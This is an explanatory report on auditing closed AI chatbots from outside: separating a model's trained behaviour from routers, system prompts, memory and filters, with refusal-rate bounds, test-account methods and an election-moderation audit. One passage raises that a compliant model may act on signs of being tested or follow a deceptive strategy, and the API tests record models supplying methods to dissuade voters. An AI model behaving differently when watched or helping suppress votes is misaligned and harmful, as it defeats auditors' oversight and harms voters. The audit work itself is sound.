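# Separating a Model's Own Behaviour from Filters and Prompts in Outside Audits of Closed AI Systems

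## What lies between a user and the model

A closed AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on its developer's servers, and people can send it messages and receive answers but can't get a copy of the model. In an outside audit, researchers, journalists or regulators study how such a system behaves by sending it inputs and drawing conclusions from the outputs they record, often with no more access than a paying customer. The main difficulty is that the trained model and the software around it produce each answer together, and the auditor sees only the result.

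A language model is a large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training and then freezes. Given some text, the model uses them to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A deployment layer is anything outside the weights that changes what goes into the model or what comes out. Developers draw this line themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) limits its scope to "the model, not the entire product", which excludes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

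### The path of one message

Suppose a user opens the app (the consumer product on a website or phone) and asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) shows most of the steps that follow in a single diagram, and the companies' help pages describe the account checks and the routing. The order below is simplified, as products arrange the steps differently and skip some.

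| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age check | Account history, subscription, any proof of age | Permissions and an age category | The company, sometimes with an outside verifier |
| Router | The message and the account's settings | A choice of model | The company; users and workplace administrators in part |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions | Text placed before the user's message | The company |
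| Memory | Saved facts, preferences, earlier chats | More text for the model to read | The company's software, working on the user's material |
| Search | A query | Passages from web pages | The company picks them; strangers wrote them |
| Input filter | The assembled text | A pass, a stop or a transfer to another model | The company |
| Model | The assembled text | Token probabilities, from which software draws a response | The company, through training |
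| Output filter | The response, whole or in part | The same response, a fragment or a replacement | The company |
| Display | Whatever is left | Formatted text, labels and notices | The company |

A user's account can affect both which content limits apply and how much of a chat reaches the model. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave, and an adult whom the system misjudges can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside firm. Accounts in the teen category get less graphic violence and less romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-6 Astra model applies different boundaries for users under 18, so the age category presumably reaches the model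 as well as the filters. The amount of text a model can take in depends on the subscription. In June 2026, OpenAI listed the limit for GPT-5.5 Instant as 16,000 tokens on a free account, 32,000 on the Plus plan and 128,000 on Pro. The same model could therefore receive all of a long chat on one account but only part of it on another.

A router decides which model answers. ChatGPT can choose between a faster and a slower model depending on how complex the question is, and TechRadar found this setting switched on by default in 2026. Routers can also choose a model based on the subject of a message. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company had begun testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional messages to a different model, one message at a time, so two consecutive answers in one chat could come from different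 models.

Next the software assembles the text that the model will read. The system prompt, which users seldom see, comes first, followed by any saved memories and search results. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the prompt for its Claude apps, but that chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions. Lin distinguishes three things called "memory": information encoded in the weights, the text currently in front of the model, and records that the product stores elsewhere and inserts when they seem relevant. Here, "memory layer" refers only to the stored records. The system prompt is also a layer outside the weights, but it affects the output only through them. OpenAI trains its models to rank the company's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's, so a system prompt's influence depends partly on training.

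A filter is a separate classifier or word list that screens text and can stop or replace it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. They cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. On screen, a block, where a filter stops or replaces text, can look much like a refusal, where the model itself writes an answer declining the request.

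If the question about cleaning products passes, it reaches the model, which returns a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule then picks the token. It may always take the most likely one, or draw at random with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Lin counts this rule as part of the product, since the same weights can produce cautious or varied text depending on it. If the output is a command to run a search, the results are added to the input and the model runs again.

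An output filter can still cut the response off midway. The app then adds formatting and notices to the text that gets through, and may show only a summary of the reasoning that the model produced before its answer.

### Three meanings of "base model"

In technical papers, "base model" usually means the pretrained weights. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A model trained only in this way continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The public rarely has access to a closed system's base model.

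Other writers use "base model" to mean the post-trained weights. After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of response that human raters preferred. OpenAI uses the term for chat models trained this way when it promises business customers virtually unlimited messages with "eligible base models". *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses it for whichever model generates candidate responses for a second model to check. Developers also use "base model" for the bare API, meaning whatever the API returns when they have added no instructions of their own.

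From here on, "the model" means the post-trained weights as the company runs them, including the effects of refusal training but excluding filters, prompts and anything else the company adds around them. A disposition is how the model tends to respond to a kind of input under stated conditions, including conditions that never occur in the product.

This choice follows from how post-training works. Lin argues that instruction tuning and RLHF alter the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so the common picture of a neutral core with a detachable safety filter on top is wrong. External filters also exist, and Lin's example of a system with both trained restrictions and external filters is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite responses about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.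 The weights also carry censorship, and because independent groups had access to them, they could reduce it by further training the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions. For closed systems, Lin writes, "the boundary between weight-level behavior and external filtering is empirically opaque".

### The API is a deployed system too

Developers send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). They write their own system prompt and avoid most of what the app adds. This brings auditors closer to the model, which makes the API attractive to them, but the API has layers of its own. How much the answers differ between the app and the API has to be measured.

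The layers between a user and the model can include text that the developer using the API did not write. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the source of the date (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). The test is good evidence that OpenAI was inserting text at the time, but it does not show what else that text contained.

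Filters on the API vary by company. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers for cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, plus a category for other harms. In Anthropic's apps, a request that one of these classifiers blocks may go to another Claude model by default. On the API, the request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback. The same request, first sent to the same model, can therefore return an answer in an app and an empty response on the API.

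OpenAI's checks depend on the sender as well as the request. OpenAI sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk, and may hold back a response while it runs more checks. If an organisation repeatedly crosses a high threshold, it gets errors and a warning. If it carries on, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. An auditor who sends a large batch of risky prompts can thus change how OpenAI treats later prompts. OpenAI also applies additional checks to individual requests from organisations that have arranged for it to retain none of their data.

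More companies may stand between the API and the user. A wrapper is software built on another company's API that adds its own prompts, filters or tools; many customer-service bots are wrappers. A broker resells access and passes requests on to a host. For example, Vercel lets developers call GPT-6 Astra with a Vercel key and with options that OpenAI's own software does not define. Hosts can also receive updates at different times. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, the change reached its own apps and API first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. In the meantime, requests to the same model could go through different filters depending on where the developer had bought access.

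### Why audits miss the layers between

Most audits test only one end of this path. *Caught in the Cascade*, an April 2025 workshop paper by Neumann and Singh, divides them into tests of the foundation model (the general-purpose model beneath many products), which tend to use benchmarks under controlled conditions, and tests of finished applications, which record what users get. Researchers who study system prompts, memory or filters mostly study one at a time.

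In the paper's example, a user tells a mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, which triggers the product's guidelines for workplace counselling. A safety filter then combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, and testing the application would show the intervention the user received, but neither test would explain how a passing remark became a high-priority case.

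Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this a cascade. Each component acts on the previous one's output, so effects can amplify, dampen or cancel one another. Both papers rely on an invented case, and neither measures how often cascades occur. Anthropic's design for Fable 5 contains a small real cascade. A remembered fact or an uploaded file can trigger a classifier, the blocked request moves to an Opus model, and the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back.

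The most natural method of audit, removing one layer to see what changes, can mislead when the layers form a cascade. Suppose a chatbot blocks a question only when memory supplies a certain fact and the filter screens it. Removing either layer ends the block, so each looks like the whole cause. Or suppose the filter stops requests that the model would have refused anyway. Removing the filter then doesn't change whether the user gets an answer, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the filter does nothing. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to vary the layers in combination, but an outsider can seldom switch off even one.

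Even insiders cannot always see the whole system. Neumann and Singh point out that one organisation may supply a model, a second may host it and a third may adapt it, with each seeing mainly the part it manages. Open weights would help only partly, because the software around the model can stay hidden.

Their own classification is less useful for locating a behaviour because it sorts components by effect. It groups safety filters with refusal mechanisms as "restrictive", and system prompts with RLHF as "behavioural", so both categories mix what is in the weights with what is outside them. Ramnauth and colleagues come closer to what an auditor needs by sorting safeguards according to where they act: in training, in the prompt or decoding, in an external filter, in the application's framework, or on an AI agent's actions.

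### What depends on the source

Developers who build on the API get the model but not the app's filters. If ChatGPT avoids a harmful answer only because of a filter in the app, a tutoring service built on the same model may give that answer to its pupils. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool, but its *Safety best practices* lets them choose whether to use it or build their own. If the model itself avoids the answer, the tutoring service will too, unless its own prompt or tools change that behaviour.

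The source of a behaviour also affects how long a finding about it stays true. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and adjust other layers nearly as fast. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that, by design, weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users who got a poor answer on those subjects could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Within days, after researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune that it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model from that week on.

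Changing the weights takes longer because the company has to retrain and retest the model. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead and acknowledges that its models' training may lag behind the text.

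## Deciding what the audit is to show

Before sending the first prompt, an auditor has to decide what a finding will be about, because that determines which layers the test must rule out. Suppose a chatbot gives no answer to 60% of a set of questions about drug overdoses. The auditor could report this as a fact about the app, about an API endpoint (the address where developers send requests to a particular model) or about the model itself.

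### Three claims from one result

"This app leaves 60% of these questions unanswered" is the easiest claim to support. The auditor needs responses from the app, on accounts like those the claim covers, over a stated period, and enough of them to rule out chance. The auditor doesn't need to know which layer was responsible. The claim applies only to that app as it was on those dates.

To support the claim "This API endpoint leaves 60% of them unanswered", an auditor needs to send requests and record the model name, host, system prompt and settings used. The claim covers everything behind the endpoint, including any filters and any hidden text of the kind Willison found in GPT-5's API. It doesn't apply to the app or to another host that sells the same model.

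The claim "This model is disposed to leave 60% of them unanswered" is about the weights, so it is also a prediction about products that nobody has built yet. To support it, the auditor has to show that the questions reached the model, that the model itself wrote the non-answers, and that the rate holds across the conditions the claim covers. Outsiders can seldom show directly that a question reached the model, so they may be tempted to test an endpoint and report the result as a finding about the model. A study from August 2026 shows when that inference is safe.

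### The help-seeker study

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how models treat a person in distress. GPT-4.1 played seven invented help-seekers, each of whom had a specified personality and had just learned that a close relative has dementia. Each help-seeker talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 for up to ten turns a side, for 28 conversations in total. All four models wrote more than the help-seekers, with between 1.79 and 3.26 words for each of theirs and turns that averaged roughly 280 to 590 words. The models also tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation.

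The researchers accessed the models through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting models from several companies. They set Azure's content filter to its minimum, used "the provider default minimal system prompt" and fixed the temperature at zero. They therefore wrote that the behaviour "should be attributed to the models themselves", but added that commercial assistants built on these models may behave differently.

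The filter setting alone can't justify that conclusion, because "minimum" can mean two things on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can lower the filter until it stops only content rated as high severity, but switching it off requires Microsoft's approval. Fonseca and colleagues do not specify which they did. The filter screens both prompts and responses for four categories of content, including self-harm, so it could have affected conversations with people in crisis. A separate detector for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) is on by default.

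The setting may have meant something different again for Claude. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter covers only models that Azure sells directly, and an earlier version of Microsoft's guide to Claude said that Foundry had no built-in filtering for it. Anthropic operates the Claude service on Foundry, and its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* mentions the company's own safety systems, which flag content for review. It is unclear whether they also block responses there. The same setting probably left the four models under at least two different filtering arrangements.

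None of this weakens the study's main finding much. A filter that stops or replaces text is unlikely to turn a short answer into a 500-word one, so the long turns almost certainly did not come from Azure's filter. If the study had instead reported that the models never gave instructions for self-harm, the case for attributing that result to the models themselves would be far weaker, because a filter for that content may have been running.

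The system prompt is a more serious rival explanation for the long answers, because one line asking for brief replies might have changed the result. The study therefore supports only the claim that these four models write at length in one kind of crisis, under a minimal prompt, at temperature zero. Similar behaviour in models from four companies makes it less likely that a quirk of one company's software explains the length, but all the conversations shared a host, a scenario and a simulated help-seeker. The word ratio also depends on how much GPT-4.1 wrote in the help-seeker's role.

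### What a refusal rate leaves open

Findings about refusals are harder to attribute than findings about length, because filters and models both produce non-answers. Take the chatbot that leaves 60% of questions unanswered. Let *b* be the share of prompts that an input filter blocks, and *r* the share of the remaining prompts that the model refuses. A user gets an answer only if the filter passes the prompt and the model then responds to it, so

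non-answer rate = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*).

The auditor has measured one number, and the equation has two unknowns. All of these combinations fit:

| Share of prompts the filter blocks | Share of the rest the model refuses | Share with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |

If a filter blocks half the prompts and the model answers 80% of the rest, 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so 60% of prompts go unanswered. Sending more prompts makes the 60% more precise but doesn't show which row is correct. An auditor with only this one channel can't distinguish a cautious model with no filter from a compliant model behind a heavy filter.

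Now suppose the auditor can label every non-answer correctly as a block or a refusal. Out of 1,000 prompts, the filter blocked 500, the model refused 100 and the model answered 400. The model's refusal rate on the prompts it received is therefore 20%. But the claim about the model covers all 1,000 prompts, and nobody has seen what it would have done with the 500 that never reached it. If *q* is the share of those it would have refused, its overall refusal rate is

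0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × *q* = 0.1 + 0.5*q*.

Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the rate lies anywhere from 10% to 60%. The width of this range always equals the share of prompts that the filter blocks, so an outsider can learn less about the model when the filter blocks more. A developer who gets the same model without the filter could find that it refuses as few as one in ten of these prompts or as many as six in ten. The auditor also can't tell whether this model is more or less cautious than a rival that has no filter and refuses 30% of the prompts.

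An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that the filter catches the worst prompts and that the model would refuse those at least as often as the others. Then *q* is at least 0.2 and the lower bound rises to 20%. This assumption seems reasonable, but filters also stop harmless text, which a model might answer. In Microsoft's sample code for handling a block, for example, the message that triggers the filter is an invented sentence about chopping tomatoes.

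To close the gap, the auditor would have to see the model's responses to the blocked prompts, which takes access that most outsiders lack. Outsiders can occasionally see a few when a filter fails. According to Microsoft, if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response data includes an error note. An auditor who saves those notes can identify some unfiltered responses, but can't control when the filter fails or which prompts get through.

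### Why a withheld output reveals more than a blocked input

A blocked input never reaches the model, so it is evidence only about the filter. A withheld output shows that the model received the prompt and produced text that a classifier judged harmful. Classifiers would seldom judge a plain refusal harmful, so the model probably did not simply refuse.

An output filter might instead withhold 500 of the responses to the same 1,000 prompts, leaving the user with 100 refusals and 400 answers. The strict bounds on the model's refusal rate are still 10% and 60%, since the auditor hasn't read the withheld text. But the rate would be 60% only if all 500 withheld responses were refusals that the filter's classifier mistook for harmful content. If 5% of them were, the rate would be 12.5%. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, the auditor can fairly conclude that the model tries to answer most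 of these questions.

Some refusals trigger a classifier, for instance by repeating details of the request. When Azure streams a response, it shows the text in segments until the filter detects a problem, so an auditor may be able to read the opening and check whether the model began to answer. Even if it did, the auditor cannot tell whether the withheld text was accurate or dangerous.

### Whether a model has behaviour of its own

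The argument so far depends on the model having a refusal rate of its own. A sceptic could deny that it has one, because every response depends on a prompt, its format and a decoding rule. Lin traces the familiar "assistant voice" partly to long, cautious system prompts and low-temperature decoding, and argues that neither is intrinsic to the model.

There is evidence that some apparent traits are products of the test. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires written for people. Good questionnaires include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Across five personality traits, the correlations between average scores on the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993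 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. A model that agreed more with an item also tended to agree more with its opposite.

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models on the personality test to this habit of favouring one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. A different choice of questions could make the same model appear to have a different personality. The habit was weaker in proprietary models but still present.

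Prompts also have a large effect. *EigenBench* (2025) reports value-alignment scores for five models, each run under five personas such as "utilitarian" and "corporate". The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21%. The researchers interpret the model's share as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. But the split depends on the personas they chose, and five similar ones would presumably have given the model a much larger share.

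This is a good objection to statements like "this model is cautious", but it fails against statements that include their conditions. Sugar is soluble even though it dissolves only in some liquids. In the same way, a disposition to refuse can be defined as

P(refusal | type of prompt, system prompt, format, decoding rule).

A refusal rate measured under stated conditions is a property of the weights because different weights could give a different rate under the same conditions. On this view, an empty system prompt is one condition among many and doesn't reveal the "true" model any better than the others. The finding is also narrower, because a refusal rate measured under an empty prompt doesn't cover a wrapper that tells the model to play a character, unless the auditor tests that condition as well.

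Conditional tendencies are worth measuring only if they predict something, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed models from six families in both directions along four scales, including risk aversion. They used easy multiple-choice questions so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. One question offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, so a model that is too risk-averse or too risk-seeking chooses badly.

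To capture this, the researchers give each question an acceptable band on the scale, from *l* to *u*. If *θ* is the model's position, its chance of choosing well is proportional to

σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and *a* sets its steepness. The product is high inside the band and falls away on both sides. Positions estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks left out of the estimate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also from 2026, offers related support: *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models are coherent enough for descriptions of their "beliefs" to predict what they do, whereas early models often weren't.

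Prediction gets riskier outside the tested conditions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the same compliant response could come from a stable value, a habit tied to signs of being tested, or a deceptive strategy. These would produce different behaviour in untested situations. In a warning that applies directly to closed systems, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that existing tests often fail to separate a model's tendency from its ability, or from refusal and policy mechanisms.

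### Whether to audit the product or the model

The main argument for auditing the product is that it is what people use. If a filter reliably catches a model's self-harm instructions, they never reach the app's users. A careful model can also be part of a harmful product, for example if search feeds it bad material. Much law also focuses on the product. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, call the deployed product the "policy-relevant unit" for Canada's proposed Bill C-34, and cite the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles as other examples of a system-level approach.

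The argument for auditing the model is that a filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. Other products built on the same weights, like the tutoring service imagined earlier, may run weaker filters or none. A product audit that finds no harm can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter, so it can't show what would happen if someone removed the filter. The law isn't uniform on this point either. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering propensities, or a model's behavioural tendencies.

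The right choice depends on who will use the finding. A regulator of consumer chatbots needs results from the product. A hospital choosing a model for its support line needs a test of the endpoint with the hospital's own system prompt and filter settings. Someone deciding whether to sell access with the filters off needs to know how the model behaves without them, and the auditor needs deeper access to test that.

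Without that access, an auditor should normally claim only what the app or the endpoint did. An auditor who attributes the result to the model will overstate the model's safety if a filter prevented the harm, and will blame the wrong company if a wrapper's prompt caused it.

### Recording which object was tested

Readers can check an attribution only if the auditor reports the set-up in enough detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist for this. Auditors who use it justify their choices, state their assumptions and describe the limitations of their work. They also use it to report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. The most useful entries for working out where a behaviour comes from are whether the test covered the model alone or also the software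 around it, whether it measured what the system can do or what it tends to do, and whether safeguards were on.

Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, and scored each item from 0 to 2 for how fully the reports disclosed it. The average score was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated but 0.35 for their access and resources, which just seven reports specified at all. Only 2 of the 21 governance frameworks the researchers examined called for reporting on access.

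The help-seeker study does better than most of those reports would suggest, but a full card would still add useful detail:

| Item | What Fonseca and colleagues report | What a full card would add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version labels, such as GPT-4.1 of April 14, 2025 | Nothing essential |
| Route and dates | Azure AI Foundry, June to August 2026 | Who ran each model and on whose servers |
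| System prompt | The provider's default minimal prompt | The exact wording for each model |
| Filters | Azure's filter at its minimum | High severity only or fully off, and what applied to Claude |
| Settings | Temperature 0, up to ten turns a side | The same test at other temperatures |

For an audit of refusals, the card should also give separate counts of blocked prompts, withheld responses, refusals and cases the auditor couldn't classify. An outsider will have to write "unknown" in some places, such as the version of a filter inside an app, but this still shows readers which explanations remain open.

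Under the checklist, a report should also state obsolescence criteria, meaning the changes that would make a finding out of date. Staufer and colleagues suggest substantial further training, changed components or a new context of use, but none of the 20 reports gave any criteria. The criteria should match the claim. They should be any new system prompt or filter for a finding about an app, and a change to the weights for a finding about the model.

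## Collecting what users see with test accounts and scraping

To support a claim about an app, an auditor has to collect what the app shows its users. Companies rarely hand over that material, so most auditors rely on methods that researchers developed for search engines and social media.

### Audit designs from before chatbots

These methods grew out of tests for racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect discrimination in housing. In a now-common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily or Lakisha and compare the replies. They assign the names at random, so a consistent difference in replies points to the name as the cause. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted the approach to online platforms and set out five audit designs.

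The most direct way to audit a platform is a code audit, in which researchers read its algorithm. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much even if companies agreed to it, because a complicated program's behaviour depends on the data it receives. The problem is worse for a language model, since nobody can read its weights the way a programmer reads code.

A scraping audit sends a site many requests and saves what comes back. A journalist at The Atlantic worked through Netflix's web addresses this way in 2014 and counted 76,897 film categories. Scraping suits large samples and can measure how often an app blocks a set of questions. But the requests don't come from any particular kind of user, so scraping can't show whether a teenager and an adult would get the same answers.

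In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create test accounts that imitate users. Because they control what the platform knows about each account, they can change a single trait, such as age, and see whether the answers change. This method is good at identifying causes, but only among the traits the researchers thought to vary, and the test accounts may not behave like real users.

In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers replace the scripts. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because US computer-crime law seemed less likely to apply to a person using a site than to a program doing the same thing. If testers use their own accounts, those accounts have real histories, though these differ in ways the auditor can't control. Users can also share records of their ordinary use instead of running tests.

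Chatbots complicate all of these designs. Asking the same question twice can produce two different answers, so one response is weak evidence. The answers are free text, so a judge has to label each one before the auditor can count them. Earlier messages affect later answers. Because people can type anything into a chatbot, the auditor's choice of prompts largely determines the result. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a later survey co-written by Sandvig, had already described the content that algorithms select as dynamic and short-lived. A chatbot's answer may exist only in one user's history.

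### Running the test accounts

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, has described how it audits chatbots. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the manual procedure, and *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (AI Forensics, 2024) covers the software. The procedure below combines advice from both with steps that follow from how the deployment layers work.

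The auditor first chooses the age, country, language and subscription of the user each account will imitate. Otherwise, the accounts take on whatever details the auditor's own computer and payment card supply, and the results don't describe any particular group of users. Age has become especially important on ChatGPT because it can now determine which version the auditor is testing. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections around self-harm and romantic chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

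Next the auditor creates matched accounts that differ in one trait. Suppose a 15-year-old's account and a 30-year-old's account send the same 200 prompts, and the app leaves 40% unanswered for the teenager and 25% for the adult. If the accounts also differ in country or subscription, the auditor can't tell which trait caused the gap. Even with perfect matching, the gap shows only that age matters, not whether the age category acted through the router, the system prompt or a filter. Running two identical accounts as well helps the auditor measure noise, because any difference between them is noise. The auditor should also check which age category the app applied, as OpenAI's age estimate can override the stated date of birth.

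The browser has to be free of old cookies and sessions, which could link the test to a real person's history. Stanusch and colleagues recommend a clean research browser, a private window and, where the site allows it, no login at all. Tests of age or subscription need a login, so the auditor has to open a new account for them and switch off its memory.

Each prompt then gets a new chat. In a shared chat, the model reads every earlier question, and an innocent question about doses may look different after ten about overdoses. A filter's effects can also carry over, so an auditor who stayed in a Fable 5 chat after a block could end up testing Opus by accident. However, using a new chat for each prompt misses the long conversations that real people have. An auditor who wants to study those has to treat each whole conversation as one observation.

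The auditor should also put the prompts in random order, in case the product changes during the test. If all the English prompts run on Monday and all the German ones on Thursday, and the company loosens a filter on Wednesday, the change will look like a difference between languages. Repeating prompts also helps, and Stanusch and colleagues advise asking each question at least twice.

Auditors have to send prompts slowly, because rapid requests can set off bot checks or use up an account's allowance, after which the app may return errors or switch to a smaller model. A script that counts an error page as a non-answer will overstate how often the app withholds answers.

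Finally, the auditor saves the complete page, the time and, ideally, a screen recording. The page's code may mark a block as different from an ordinary answer, and copied text loses that mark. A recording preserves text that a filter removes after the user has begun to read it, and lets other people check the work. When the Associated Press covered an audit of ChatGPT in 2025, its reporters reviewed more than three hours of the researchers' chats, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

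AI Forensics automated much of this for Microsoft's Copilot. Its software fills question templates with the names of parties or topics and translates them. It then routes each request through the right country, operates a browser as a person would and stores the whole conversation. In the first full run, 119 templates and 512 names and topics produced 11,164 prompts. Each template carries a revision date, so the researchers can discard answers to a version that contained a typo.

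### The 2024 election audit

In October 2023, AI Forensics found factual errors in about 30% of the answers that Copilot, then called Bing Chat, gave to questions about elections in Germany and Switzerland. The following spring, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur got chatbots to recommend disinformation as a campaign tactic. Google and Microsoft added election safeguards after Nieuwsuur told them about this. *Chatbots*, a July 2024 report by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, measured how consistently those safeguards worked.

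The researchers wrote 100 questions that a voter might ask, half about the EU elections and half about the US ones, and translated them into nine more languages. A script submitted all 1,000 versions to Copilot twice, from Dutch internet addresses. The researchers typed a sample of 100 into Gemini and ChatGPT by hand. They tested the APIs with a separate list of ten English prompts that asked for help with campaigning.

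| System | Route | Queries | Share moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Website | 100, by hand | 98% |
| Copilot | Website | 2,000, by script | 52% |
| ChatGPT | Website | 100, by hand | 0% |
| Three Gemini models | API | 30, by script | 0% |
| Eight OpenAI models | API | 80, by script | 0% |

How often Copilot's safeguard blocked election questions depended heavily on the language. For the EU elections, it blocked 90% of the questions in English, 80% in Polish and 72% in French, but only 28% in German. Stanusch and colleagues later gave the English figure as 93%. For the US elections, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German.

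The contrast between Gemini's website and its API suggests that Google's safeguard sat outside the weights. The 98% and the 0% aren't directly comparable because the prompts differed, but the same ten campaign prompts were tested on both the website and the API. In April 2024, Gemini's website declined all ten in English. In July, none of the three Gemini models declined any of them through the API. If Google had trained the models to avoid elections, the API responses should have shown some sign of it, so the safeguard was probably a filter in the app or an instruction in its system prompt. This isn't certain, because the tests were eleven weeks apart and the website may have run a different version of the model.

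For Copilot, the best evidence is in the web page. Every moderated answer was the same stock phrase, beginning "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". It appeared in a part of the page labelled as a disclaimer, in place of the part that normally holds an answer. Romano and colleagues concluded that a layer behind the website was blocking the output. ChatGPT, which also ran on OpenAI's models, answered most of the sampled questions in depth, so Microsoft's layer probably explains the difference better than the model does.

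Copilot's moderation rate also varied when the researchers changed only the name of the election in a question, from 62% for "Euro" to 81% for "European parliamentary". A word list or a classifier that works best in English could easily produce this pattern, but so could a model's trained refusals, which may also vary with wording and language. This evidence would therefore be weak without the stock phrase and the page code.

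Stanusch and colleagues call a layer on top of the model "active" moderation and changes made by further training "passive" moderation. Their audit covers only active moderation. The API test hints at what the models might have written without it. In one prompt, an imaginary Eurosceptic politician wanted to dissuade Dutch people from voting, and five of the eleven models supplied methods. The other six must have responded differently, perhaps by proposing a milder campaign, but the researchers' two labels, moderated and unmoderated, don't distinguish those responses from the five that supplied methods.

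The Copilot figures were soon out of date. About three months later, Stanusch and colleagues put 50 of the EU questions to Copilot again and found that the moderation rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They discovered the change by chance. They typed these questions by hand, whereas a script had sent the originals, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. ChatGPT's lack of election moderation didn't last either. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI launched days before the US vote, did moderate election content, but inconsistently, and that the same prompt did not always produce the same outcome.

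### When only the API is open

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes a much larger collection from the same period, with 598,717 responses to 817 prompts about the September 2024 state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. The German non-profit could automate collection from Copilot's website, but technical restrictions prevented this for Gemini and ChatGPT, so it used the APIs for Google's and OpenAI's models.

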